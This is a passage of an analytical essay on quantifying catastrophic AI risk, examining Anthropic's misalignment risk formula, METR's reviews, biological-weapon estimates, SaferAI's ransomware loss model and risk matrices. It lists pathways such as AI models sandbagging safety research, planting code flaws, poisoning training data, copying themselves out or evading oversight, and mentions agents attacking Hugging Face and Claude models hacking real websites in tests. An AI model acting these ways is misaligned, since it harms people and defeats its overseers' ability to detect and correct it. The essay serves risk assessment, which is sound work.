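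Anthropic lists eight pathways and does not count honest mistakes. A model could hold back its effort on safety research in general or sabotage particular studies. It could plant flaws in code, or poison training data, to help misaligned successors. It could copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without permission. It could also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments.

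The quantity to be estimated, R, is the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in these models that mitigation fails to prevent. It has three parts:

R = R(covered) + R(uncovered) + R(engineered)

R(covered) is harm through the eight pathways from misalignment that emerged without anyone intending it. R(uncovered) is harm from such misalignment by any other route. R(engineered) is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose. Anthropic then divides the covered part into three types of misalignment and gives each type three factors:

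R(covered) = p₁h₁q₁ + p₂h₂q₂ + p₃h₃q₃

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | Probability that this type of misalignment occurs |
| h | Expected catastrophic harm if it occurs, before mitigation |
| q | Fraction of that harm that mitigation fails to prevent |
| Subscript 1 | Known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think exists |
| Subscript 2 | Unknown, severe and *pervasive* misalignment, which appears across a broad range of inputs |
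| Subscript 3 | Unknown, severe and *context-dependent* misalignment, which appears in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss |

Misalignment is "severe" if it could contribute to one of the eight pathways, so milder unknown forms add nothing to the covered part. The definition of R has no time limit, so it can include delayed deaths from sabotage that an annual count would miss.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi calls these steps accounting identities, which are true by definition. He doubts that anyone could add up the expected harm from individual computations. An identity can still be useful because it shows which judgements a conclusion depends on.

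The three-factor product is an identity only if q is the fraction of *harm* that gets through, which can be very different from the fraction of *incidents* that do. Suppose that misalignment, if it occurs, has a 99% chance of threatening 100 lives and a 1% chance of threatening a million. Safeguards would save 99% of the lives in the smaller case but only 20% in the larger one. The average harm before mitigation is 10,099 deaths, and the average share of an incident's harm that gets through is 1.79%. Multiplying the two gives about 181 deaths, but the correct figure is 8,001, about 44 times as high, because the safeguards are less effective in the larger case, which accounts for most of the expected deaths. Anthropic's claim that harm is "likely to be mitigated" sounds more like a statement about incidents.

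### The ratings

Anthropic supports the estimate with eight numbered claims. Five of them rate the factors of the covered part, and two deal with the parts outside it:

| Part of the risk | Probability (p) | Harm if it occurs (h) | Unmitigated fraction (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | High | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
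| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, jointly with h (Claim 4) | Low, jointly with p (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Uncovered pathways | Low overall (Claim 7) | | |
| Engineered misalignment | Low overall (Claim 8) | | |

Known misalignment is likely, since Anthropic has already seen examples. It considers them concerning but not catastrophic because the models seemed to be trying to do well at their tasks. It argues that a model with context-dependent misalignment would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models are not capable enough to do so. Claim 7 depends on the list of eight pathways being good enough. Claim 8 depends on engineered misalignment being hard to hide and on few people having a reason to attempt it.

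The remaining claim, Claim 1, is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to evade the oversight Anthropic relies on. It affects most of the factors in the formula, though it isn't a rating of any of them. If a model can't hide its misbehaviour, observing none is good evidence that there is little. As thezvi notes, Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

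This matters for Claim 3, which combines four arguments. Anthropic rates unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" based on an examination of the actual training process, and "unlikely" based on the alignment assessment. It concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely" overall. If each argument independently cut the odds by a factor of four, together they would cut them by a factor of 256, but if all four depended entirely on misalignment being visible, the combined cut would be much closer to four. The actual cut is presumably somewhere in between, but readers can't tell where from the verbal ratings.

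### What "low" and "catastrophic" mean

Anthropic calls a computation misaligned if it could plausibly influence the model's output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's written principles for Claude). Anthropic is much less precise about the size of the harm. It describes catastrophic outcomes in words, and its misalignment estimate doesn't include a number of deaths or dollars. According to thezvi, Anthropic also has no strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", so the final rating is partly a matter of impression.

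Harms of different sizes all go into the same total. Anthropic assesses the eight pathways individually, and in its argument about mitigation it distinguishes reversible from irreversible threats and internal from external use of the models. None of these divisions is by size, although an irreversible threat will often be a large one. Pooling is legitimate for expected harm, which, unlike a severity floor, gives a larger catastrophe more weight, but only if there is an estimate of each harm's size to multiply by its probability.

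"Low" also has a less definite meaning for a harm than for a probability. A probability cannot exceed 1, so most readers would agree that 80% is not low. Harm has no comparable upper limit short of the whole population. A thousand deaths is low compared with a pandemic but extremely high compared with an ordinary industrial accident.

### Multiplying the words

The following example uses invented but plausible ranges to show how widely the ratings can be interpreted. For probability, "high" means 50% to 100%, "somewhat low" 10% to 40%, "low" 1% to 10%, and "very low" 0.1% to 1%. "Low" harm means an average of 100 to 10,000 deaths.

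| Type of misalignment | p | h | q | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 50–100% | 100–10,000 | 1–10% | 0.5–1,000 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | with h | 100–10,000 for p × h | 1–10% | 1–1,000 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.1–1% | no rating | 10–40% | 0.0001h–0.004h |

For known misalignment, the highest product is 2,000 times the lowest. If the errors in the three factors are independent, the factors are unlikely to all fall at the same end of their ranges. But if each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of products still spans a factor of more than 100. Two readers who accept every rating could therefore estimate expected tolls as far apart as 5 deaths and 500.

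The missing harm rating has a larger effect. Without it, the entry for pervasive misalignment is only a multiple of an unknown number, and so is the total:

| Average deaths if pervasive misalignment occurs (h₂) | Expected deaths from it | Total for all three types |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1–40 | about 3–2,000 |
| 1 million | 100–4,000 | about 100–6,000 |
| 1 billion | 100,000–4 million | about 100,000–4 million |

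If the average harm were above 20 million deaths, even the most favourable reading of the pervasive entry would exceed the least favourable reading of the other two combined. Even a 1 in 400 chance of killing all eight billion people, with no deaths otherwise, would bring the average to 20 million. Anthropic has good reason to leave the size of the harm unrated, because nobody knows how much damage a thoroughly misaligned model could do. But without some upper limit on that harm, a low probability doesn't show that the expected harm is low.

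The conclusion also depends on what "very low" means. If it could mean a probability as low as one in a million, the average harm would have to exceed 20 billion deaths, more than the number of people alive, before the most favourable reading exceeded the rest. An unrated harm can therefore determine the conclusion or have no effect on it, depending on which of two ordinary interpretations of "very low" a reader chooses.

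One of the claims thezvi rejects is Claim 6, that harm from unknown pervasive misalignment is somewhat likely to be mitigated. He expects mitigation to fail because, if such misalignment exists, Anthropic has already failed to detect it. The objection is strong because the definition of the category links the two factors, but its numerical effect is limited. Raising the unmitigated fraction from 10% to 100% would multiply the entry by ten, while raising the average harm from a million deaths to a billion would multiply it by a thousand.

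Even when risks are rated in words, the total can't be smaller than any of its parts. Anthropic rates engineered misalignment "low", and thezvi points out that this alone makes the overall risk at least low. Anthropic nevertheless maintains that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Both statements could be true if "low" covers a wide range and refers to a smaller risk in Claim 8 than in the final rating, but then Anthropic is using the word in two senses.

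### Automated research

Anthropic does not estimate the expected harm from automated research and development. It describes possible consequences, including a dictatorship gaining a lasting lead in AI, misaligned models causing humanity to lose control of civilisation, and extremely fast progress in AI. It considers effects of this size at least plausible once AI can do nearly everything that people do to advance research. But it finds the probabilities difficult to assess, and its staff have not agreed on a figure.

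Anthropic justifies the low rating mostly by arguing that the models are not yet capable enough. The company tests whether a model can diagnose technical problems that Anthropic's staff once had to solve, excluding those that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, could diagnose reliably. Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. It also examined whether AI was speeding up work in fields such as robotics, where the evidence included one interviewee's estimate of a 10% speedup.

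The policy sets its threshold at double the pace of AI progress before AI began to help, and Anthropic treats this as an early warning. It worries most about AI-driven research achieving, in one year, the equivalent of scaling up AI development by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion. That range describes how fast AI might improve and can't be converted directly into deaths. In terms of the misalignment formula, Anthropic describes the harm as potentially unbounded and argues that it is improbable for now. This approach is much closer to OpenAI's capability tiers than to a calculation of expected harm.

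### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's analysis of biological and chemical weapons is less formal than its misalignment formula but contains more numbers. Anthropic separates known weapons from novel ones. It assumes that a well-resourced group could make known weapons without AI, so its concern is that AI could help weaker groups make them. Novel weapons could be far more destructive, and AI might help even a well-resourced programme develop them. thezvi objects that making known weapons much easier to build would still matter for groups that could build them without AI.

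For novel weapons, Anthropic breaks a catastrophe down into three steps. It estimates that each threat actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making an attempt, that each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and that a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a chance between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall range that thezvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is what you would get by adding the chances for ten such actors. Its upper end is 400 times its lower end because the ratios between the ends of the three ranges multiply (10 × 10 × 4).

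Some of these inputs seem too low to thezvi, especially the chance that a state would make an attempt if it expected to succeed. He also reads Anthropic as accepting elsewhere that attempts are probably already under way. If an attempt were certain, each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe would rise to between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 50. He adds that the chance of success should depend on how much AI helps, which a developer's risk assessment needs to isolate. These disagreements are useful because anyone can change an input and recalculate the estimate.

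Anthropic's rough estimate is that a 1% yearly chance of a pandemic as damaging as COVID-19 could mean expected losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and that a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as such a pandemic. It considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. If "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, one COVID-sized pandemic would cost $20 trillion and the novel weapon, at ten times the damage, would cost $200 trillion. The range of probabilities then implies expected losses of $1 billion to $400 billion a year.

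Anthropic rates the biological risk from its models as low but not negligible. The rating presumably covers only the risk its models add after safeguards, while the dollar range describes the catastrophe as a whole. Stating the share that the models add would connect the rating to the dollar range and give readers at least one numerical example of what Anthropic means by "low".

### Changes between February and August

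The misalignment rating stayed at "very low" through several generations of models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". The February 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026) called the same risk sabotage and again rated it very low. In April, Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview "Very low, but higher than for previous models", which does not show the size of the increase. The June summary of the technical document for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 gave the risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the detailed assessment.

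In August the rating rose to low, which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after recent cybersecurity incidents. These included the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and cases in which Claude models had hacked real websites during tests. Raising the rating for this reason is consistent with an expected-harm approach. Suppose the best estimate of a probability is 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the real figure is 10%. The average is then 0.595%, almost six times the best estimate.

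The report does not assess cyberattacks as a separate threat. thezvi finds the omission odd, but understands the reason to be that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves. If that is the reason, Anthropic is applying a severity floor here too, and it excludes an area in which OpenAI has already classified a model as Critical.

The other clear change concerns known biological and chemical weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not cover some contractors' use of the models between May 2025 and April 2026. After discovering this, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating from very low to low. Only Anthropic's knowledge of its safeguards had changed, not the models' abilities or the people who might misuse them, which shows how much the "very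 low" rating had depended on the unmitigated fraction being small.

Accounts differ on whether the rating for automated research rose. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes it as staying at low, with less conviction than before. But METR, which reviewed the February assessment, reports that the assessment's conclusion was "very low". METR's account is probably more reliable because METR worked directly from Anthropic's document, and it implies that this rating rose too.

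### METR's reviews

In May, METR (2026) agreed with the February conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. But it thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this, and without other evidence it would probably have disagreed. It was persuaded by evidence that arrived after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field.

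Much of the criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions. It cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR recommended larger surveys with finer answer options, along with other evidence that could give earlier warning of progress.

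METR's more basic objection was to the structure of the argument, which concentrated on full automation. AI could speed up AI research substantially before it replaced every researcher, and this could also contribute to a catastrophe. An estimate of expected harm would have to include those intermediate cases, each with its own probability and consequences. Anthropic then prepared changes to the public version of the report. METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* took those changes into account and still found that the case did not adequately support its conclusion.

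METR reviewed the August report in two stages. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the misalignment estimate in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during the publication process. In a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi sums up METR's response as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

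The November review of automated research drew on much more evidence, including extensive non-public data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. However, it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, the policy's main threshold for this risk, whereas Anthropic had judged that AI was not yet doubling the pace of progress.

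## Numerical risk models and tolerances proposed for AI

Anthropic and METR can both call a risk "low" and mean different things. Several groups of researchers want developers to use numbers instead. A developer would state the most risk it will accept, estimate the risk from its model in the same units, and withhold the model if the estimate exceeds that limit. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power already work this way.

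### Setting the limit in advance

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung make the general case for such thresholds, which they define as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, a threshold might limit how many percentage points an AI system can add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung mainly argue that a numerical limit on risk concerns harm to society directly, whereas a developer who relies on capability tiers may pick the wrong capabilities. A limit can also use the same unit for every danger. A developer with one tier for biology and another for hacking might accept 100 times more risk in one area than in the other without noticing. They admit that risk estimates alone would reveal this. But a limit also commits developers to a figure beforehand, which makes it harder for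 them to decide that whatever risk they find is acceptable, as they have strong incentives to do.

The paper describes the poor quality of risk estimates as the strongest objection to its proposal. AI has caused few serious incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why the systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists and weak points in society's defences. And a risk limit gives developers a new reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to assign each outside assessor a single step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that none controls the final figure.

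For now, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A developer that exceeded one might have to run further tests or notify its board or a regulator, which could have a veto. A developer could also leave a capability tier unchanged despite a worrying risk estimate if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or the capability was very beneficial. This is sensible while estimates are so unreliable. But a developer can nearly always find some reason to distrust an estimate, so the threshold would do little to constrain developers unless they had to publish each decision to override it.

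### Turning a tolerance into safeguards

SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, has worked out how a numerical limit could govern a developer's daily decisions. Its paper *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with a *risk tolerance*, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time, using the template "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". If the severity is hard to measure, a developer can instead limit the probability of a specific scenario, for example by allowing at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

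The template and the phrase "probability times severity" are different rules. A limit set at a 1% annual chance of losing $100 million corresponds to an expected loss of $1 million a year. If the limit applies to the expected loss, a 0.001% chance of losing $100 billion is equally acceptable. If it applies to the chance of losing $100 million or more, a 0.9% chance of losing $100 billion is also acceptable, although the expected loss is $900 million a year. A developer would have to say which rule it meant. The scenario version has the same weakness as a severity floor, because "damage critical infrastructure" could mean a town losing power for a day or a continent losing it for a month.

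Campos and colleagues then translate the tolerance into two kinds of measurement. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* measures how well the safeguards work. Each level of danger requires a minimum level of protection. For example, if the tolerance is an expected loss of $10 million a year, and a model with a certain score would lead to an expected loss of $100 million a year without safeguards, the safeguards must prevent 90% of the harm. If the next model's score corresponds to an expected loss of $500 million, they must prevent 98%. Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, capability and protection) determine the third. If the safeguards cannot reach the required level, development has to stop until they can.

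Developers' existing tiers have a similar "if this capability, then these safeguards" form, but under the framework a developer would calculate the safeguards it needs from a stated tolerance. The hardest part is converting a test score into a sum of money. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of planting malicious software in a large American company by 10 percentage points. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want developers to publish their own tolerances, which none had done when the framework appeared in February 2025.

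### A model of ransomware attacks

SaferAI's researchers attempted the calculation for cybercrime in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, for attacks ranging from amateur email fraud to espionage by governments. Each model has four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

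The researchers first estimate every factor as if AI gave attackers no real help. Their most detailed example is ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In it, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in its internet-connected software, copies the company's data and then encrypts its files.

No one has a list of such groups, so Murray and colleagues estimate their number from a larger total. They assume there are 700 "affiliates", who use ransomware that others supply in return for a share of the proceeds, and that about 200 of these are ten-person groups. They estimate that 40% of the groups attack companies of this size, 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the groups that do both get in through a software flaw, which leaves about ten groups.

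They estimate the number of attempts in three ways. The group's available working time suggests 150 a year, the record of past successes suggests 350, and the number of ransoms the group would need to stay motivated suggests 400. They settle on 200 because they give the most weight to working time.

For the chance of success, they use MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage does. They treat the two preparatory stages as certain and estimate nine others:

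| Quantity | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Running malicious code | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Finding important systems and data | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spreading through the network | 50% | 65% | 80% |
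| Collecting data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Controlling the software remotely | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copying the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypting files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Multiplying the most likely probabilities for the nine stages gives a 6.4% chance that an attempt succeeds. Ten groups each making 200 attempts a year would succeed about 128 times. If each successful attack cost $1 million (an invented figure), the expected loss would be $128 million a year.

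The result ranges from about one successful attack every 12 years, if every quantity is at its low value, to about 8,500 a year, if every quantity is at its high value. Both extremes are very unlikely, since all eleven estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives a middle 90% range whose top is about 125 times its bottom. More than half of that spread, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from not knowing how many groups there are.

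Multiplying the most likely values also gives the wrong average. The number of groups is most likely ten, but it could be 30 higher and cannot be more than ten lower. To allow for this, Murray and colleagues fit a curve to each range. For quantities such as the number of groups, they use one whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

With 1 and 40 as the ends of the range, the mean number of groups is 13.5. A computer then draws a random value for every factor, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times, a method called *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each round uses only one expert's estimates, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together.

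To estimate AI's effect, the researchers asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete a particular task from one of two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts for the ransomware risk model, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed and revised their answers. In each round, every expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates, one for each combination of ten factors and five levels of AI capability.

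That was too much work to repeat for the other eight models, so Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts. On the ransomware model, which had both sets of estimates, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, so the human experts predicted a total increase in risk that was in places more than ten times as large as Claude's.

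With the AI models of October 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur email fraud. They fell in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by governments. One reason was that Claude's invented experts thought AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that Claude had given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original ones, which removed some of the highest values and lowered the mean. An estimate of expected harm can therefore fall just because the estimator is more confident.

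In the ransomware model based on the human experts' estimates, the average loss was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated results because a minority of very bad cases raised it so much. The experts' estimates were even more skewed for an AI system able to complete all the benchmark tasks.

The simulation shows how uncertain the *expected* yearly loss is, not how harm is distributed in a single year. An expected loss of $500 million could mean losing $500 million every year or a 1% chance each year of losing $50 billion. SaferAI's own template limits the chance of losing a certain amount in a year, so applying it requires the single-year distribution. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that decision makers may prefer this distribution. They also suspect that attacks can, in rare cases, cause catastrophic damage that experts struggle to include in an average, and they suggest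 modelling these cases separately.

They advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet. The models assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defenders don't improve their protection in response, and both assumptions raise the estimates. Comparing the scenarios is probably more useful than any of the totals, although the discrepancy between Claude and the human experts makes even that comparison less reliable.

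### Adding up the pathways

A decision about releasing a model needs a total across all the ways it could cause harm. Expected harms are easy to combine, because they add up whether or not the events are related. Probabilities are harder. For two independent events, Murray and colleagues add the probabilities and subtract their product, since a simple sum would count the case in which both happen twice. For *n* independent pathways, the rule becomes

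P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Each bracket is the chance that one pathway does not lead to disaster, so their product is the chance that none does.

If ten independent pathways each have a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. But some of the danger could have a shared cause. For example, in 1% of years, someone might discover a way around all the developer's safeguards, giving each pathway a 50% chance of leading to disaster. In other years, the chance for each would be about 0.5%, which keeps the average at 1%. At the extreme, one shared cause triggers all ten disasters or none.

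| How the pathways are related | Chance of any disaster | Chance of five or more | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9.6% | 1 in 41 million | 1,000 |
| Partly shared cause | 5.9% | 1 in 160 | 1,000 |
| Entirely shared cause | 1% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

The shared cause makes disasters rarer but much larger, and leaves expected deaths unchanged. Anyone who assumed independence would overestimate the chance of a disaster and underestimate the chance of five or more disasters by a factor of about 250,000. A tolerance of "no more than a 6% chance of any disaster" would favour a developer with one weakness shared by all its safeguards over a developer with ten unrelated weaknesses.

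Dependence within a pathway is more dangerous because it also changes the expected harm. Suppose an attacker has to get past a filter and then a monitoring system, each of which misses 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets through. If the same trick defeats both, 1 in 100 gets through, and expected harm is 100 times higher. Murray and colleagues reduce this problem by asking experts for the chance that each stage succeeds given that the previous one did. Touzet and colleagues find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

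The same mistake can make a total look too certain. If nine models have equally large totals and independent errors of the same size, the sum's percentage error is a third of each model's, because some errors cancel out. But all nine of SaferAI's models depend on how useful AI is to criminals. If the experts have misjudged that, most of the totals will be wrong in the same direction.

A limit also has to account for the number of pathways it covers. If a developer allows a 1% chance for each pathway, ten pathways can each pass while their combined probability approaches 10%. The developer could also bring a 2% pathway within the limit by describing it as two. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung report that American regulators once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in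 a million for all three, which is close to the sum of the old limits but lets the operator divide the total among the dangers.

### The dispute over false precision

Much of an estimate such as $128 million a year is guesswork. If the researchers had chosen 350 attempts a year instead of 200, which their evidence would have allowed, the estimate would have been 75% higher. They also had no objective data linking benchmark scores to real attacks. A developer that wanted a lower estimate could adjust a few such inputs and, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung put it, give the result a "veneer of plausibility".

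The usual reply is that developers already make these guesses but don't write them down. A company that decides its safeguards are good enough for a "High" model has made assumptions about how many people will attempt an attack and how many will succeed. Campos and colleagues argue that developers implicitly set their risk tolerance when they choose safeguards, and that most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is. Murray and colleagues add that publishing the numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree.

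Their own survey supports this. One of the nine experts gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of the earlier figure for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The researchers could spot both oddities because the answers were numbers, whereas they would have missed them if the experts had written "a moderate effect".

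The reply is a convincing defence of writing numbers down, since the verbal ratings rest on the same guesses and are harder to check. But it does not show that a single number should decide whether a company releases a model. Whether the estimate is precise enough for that decision depends on how its whole range compares with the limit. If $128 million is in the middle of a range that spans a factor of 125, the range runs from about $11 million to $1.4 billion. A developer with a limit of $5 billion could be fairly confident of meeting it, and one with a limit of $1 million could be fairly confident of exceeding it. With a limit of $100 million, the estimate would tell the developer very little about whether it met the limit.

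*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, offers one way to handle such cases. It recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for errors in the estimates, and supplementing the numbers with qualitative assessments. The wider the range, the larger the margin must be. To be 95% sure of staying below $100 million in the ransomware example, a developer would need a central estimate of about $9 million. The developer therefore has a good reason to pay for better evidence, because a narrower range would allow it to release more capable models under the same limit.

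*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a June memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, reports the conclusions of experts the initiative convened from government, industry, universities and civil society. It recommends sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, each with its own safeguards, and repeating the exercise from before training until after release. It also recommends that developers use numerical estimates wherever possible, a set of representative scenarios for risks whose error bars are unacceptably large, and capability tiers where even scenarios are impossible.

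Caputo and colleagues consider cybersecurity a good candidate for numerical risk estimates. Attacks were common before AI, so there is a baseline, and organisations already report many of them. Attackers will probably breach weakly defended systems before strongly defended ones, which should give some warning of more serious attacks. They also want companies' estimates to be comparable, because the risks from separate companies add up, and suggest that government bodies such as AI security institutes give companies information they lack about attackers.

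Choosing a method to suit the evidence is reasonable for each individual risk, but it makes the total risk harder to calculate. Caputo and colleagues cite loss of control over AI systems as an example of a risk whose severity is difficult to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. Their scheme might express cybercrime as an expected loss in dollars but loss of control only as a described scenario. Adding up the numbers would then leave out a risk that could be larger than all the others combined.

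## Risk matrices and severity bands

Experts who cannot give a single figure for the chance of losing control of an AI system may still agree that it is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. A *risk matrix* needs only ranges like this. The analyst places each scenario in a likelihood band and a severity band, then looks up the pair in a grid that gives a score or a colour. In the oil industry, according to the petroleum engineering magazine JPT, green usually means acceptable, yellow means monitor and reduce if possible, and red means unacceptable. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but acknowledges that they are popular because they are simple and work with little or no data.

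The developers' frameworks described so far rely mainly on capability tiers and verbal ratings. The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, has built a matrix for AI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) turn a method that engineers developed for spacecraft and nuclear reactors into a spreadsheet for AI developers, evaluators and regulators. When they published the paper, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests.

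### The grid in PRA for AI

Assessors work through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the parts of society it could affect. For each of these they write scenarios that lead step by step to a harm, and estimate how likely each step is given the ones before it. They then choose one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels for the outcome. The spreadsheet converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9:

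| Chance over the period | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
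| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

A ninth row, for chances of 1 in a trillion or less, contains only zeros. Assessors choose the period, such as one year or five.

Each likelihood band in the table is a factor of ten wide. The severity bands get wider as the harms grow, from a factor of 20 at the bottom to a factor of about 143 just below the top. Their edges come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 21 × 34 = 714, 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on) and rounding the results. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this accelerating scale to reflect how AI harms can cascade through society.

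The same six levels also cover money, jobs, the environment and political stability. At most levels, the death and dollar figures work out to $10 million per death, but the fourth level pairs 40,000 deaths with $40 billion, which is probably a misprint for $400 billion. As printed, a $100 billion loss belongs in the fourth level, but with the correction it would drop to the third and usually score one point lower in the grid.

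If a figure on the edge of two bands goes in the higher one, the running example comes out as follows:

| Deaths | Chance in one year | Risk level | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 5 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 10 |
| 100 million | 0.001% | 6 | 1,000 |

The largest catastrophe ranks highest, only one level above the next scenario, even though it contributes 100 times as many expected deaths.

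The spreadsheet combines scenarios by taking the highest risk level in each group, and then the highest across all groups as an overall indicator. If team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, they use the highest estimate. Taking the maximum keeps a dangerous scenario from disappearing into an average, as Wisakanto and colleagues intend, but it ignores how risks add up across scenarios. A system with one scenario at level 6 and a system with fifty of them both get a 6, even if the second system's expected harm is fifty times higher. A separate output counts the scenarios in each cell of the grid, so a careful reader can still see the difference.

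### The UK National Risk Register

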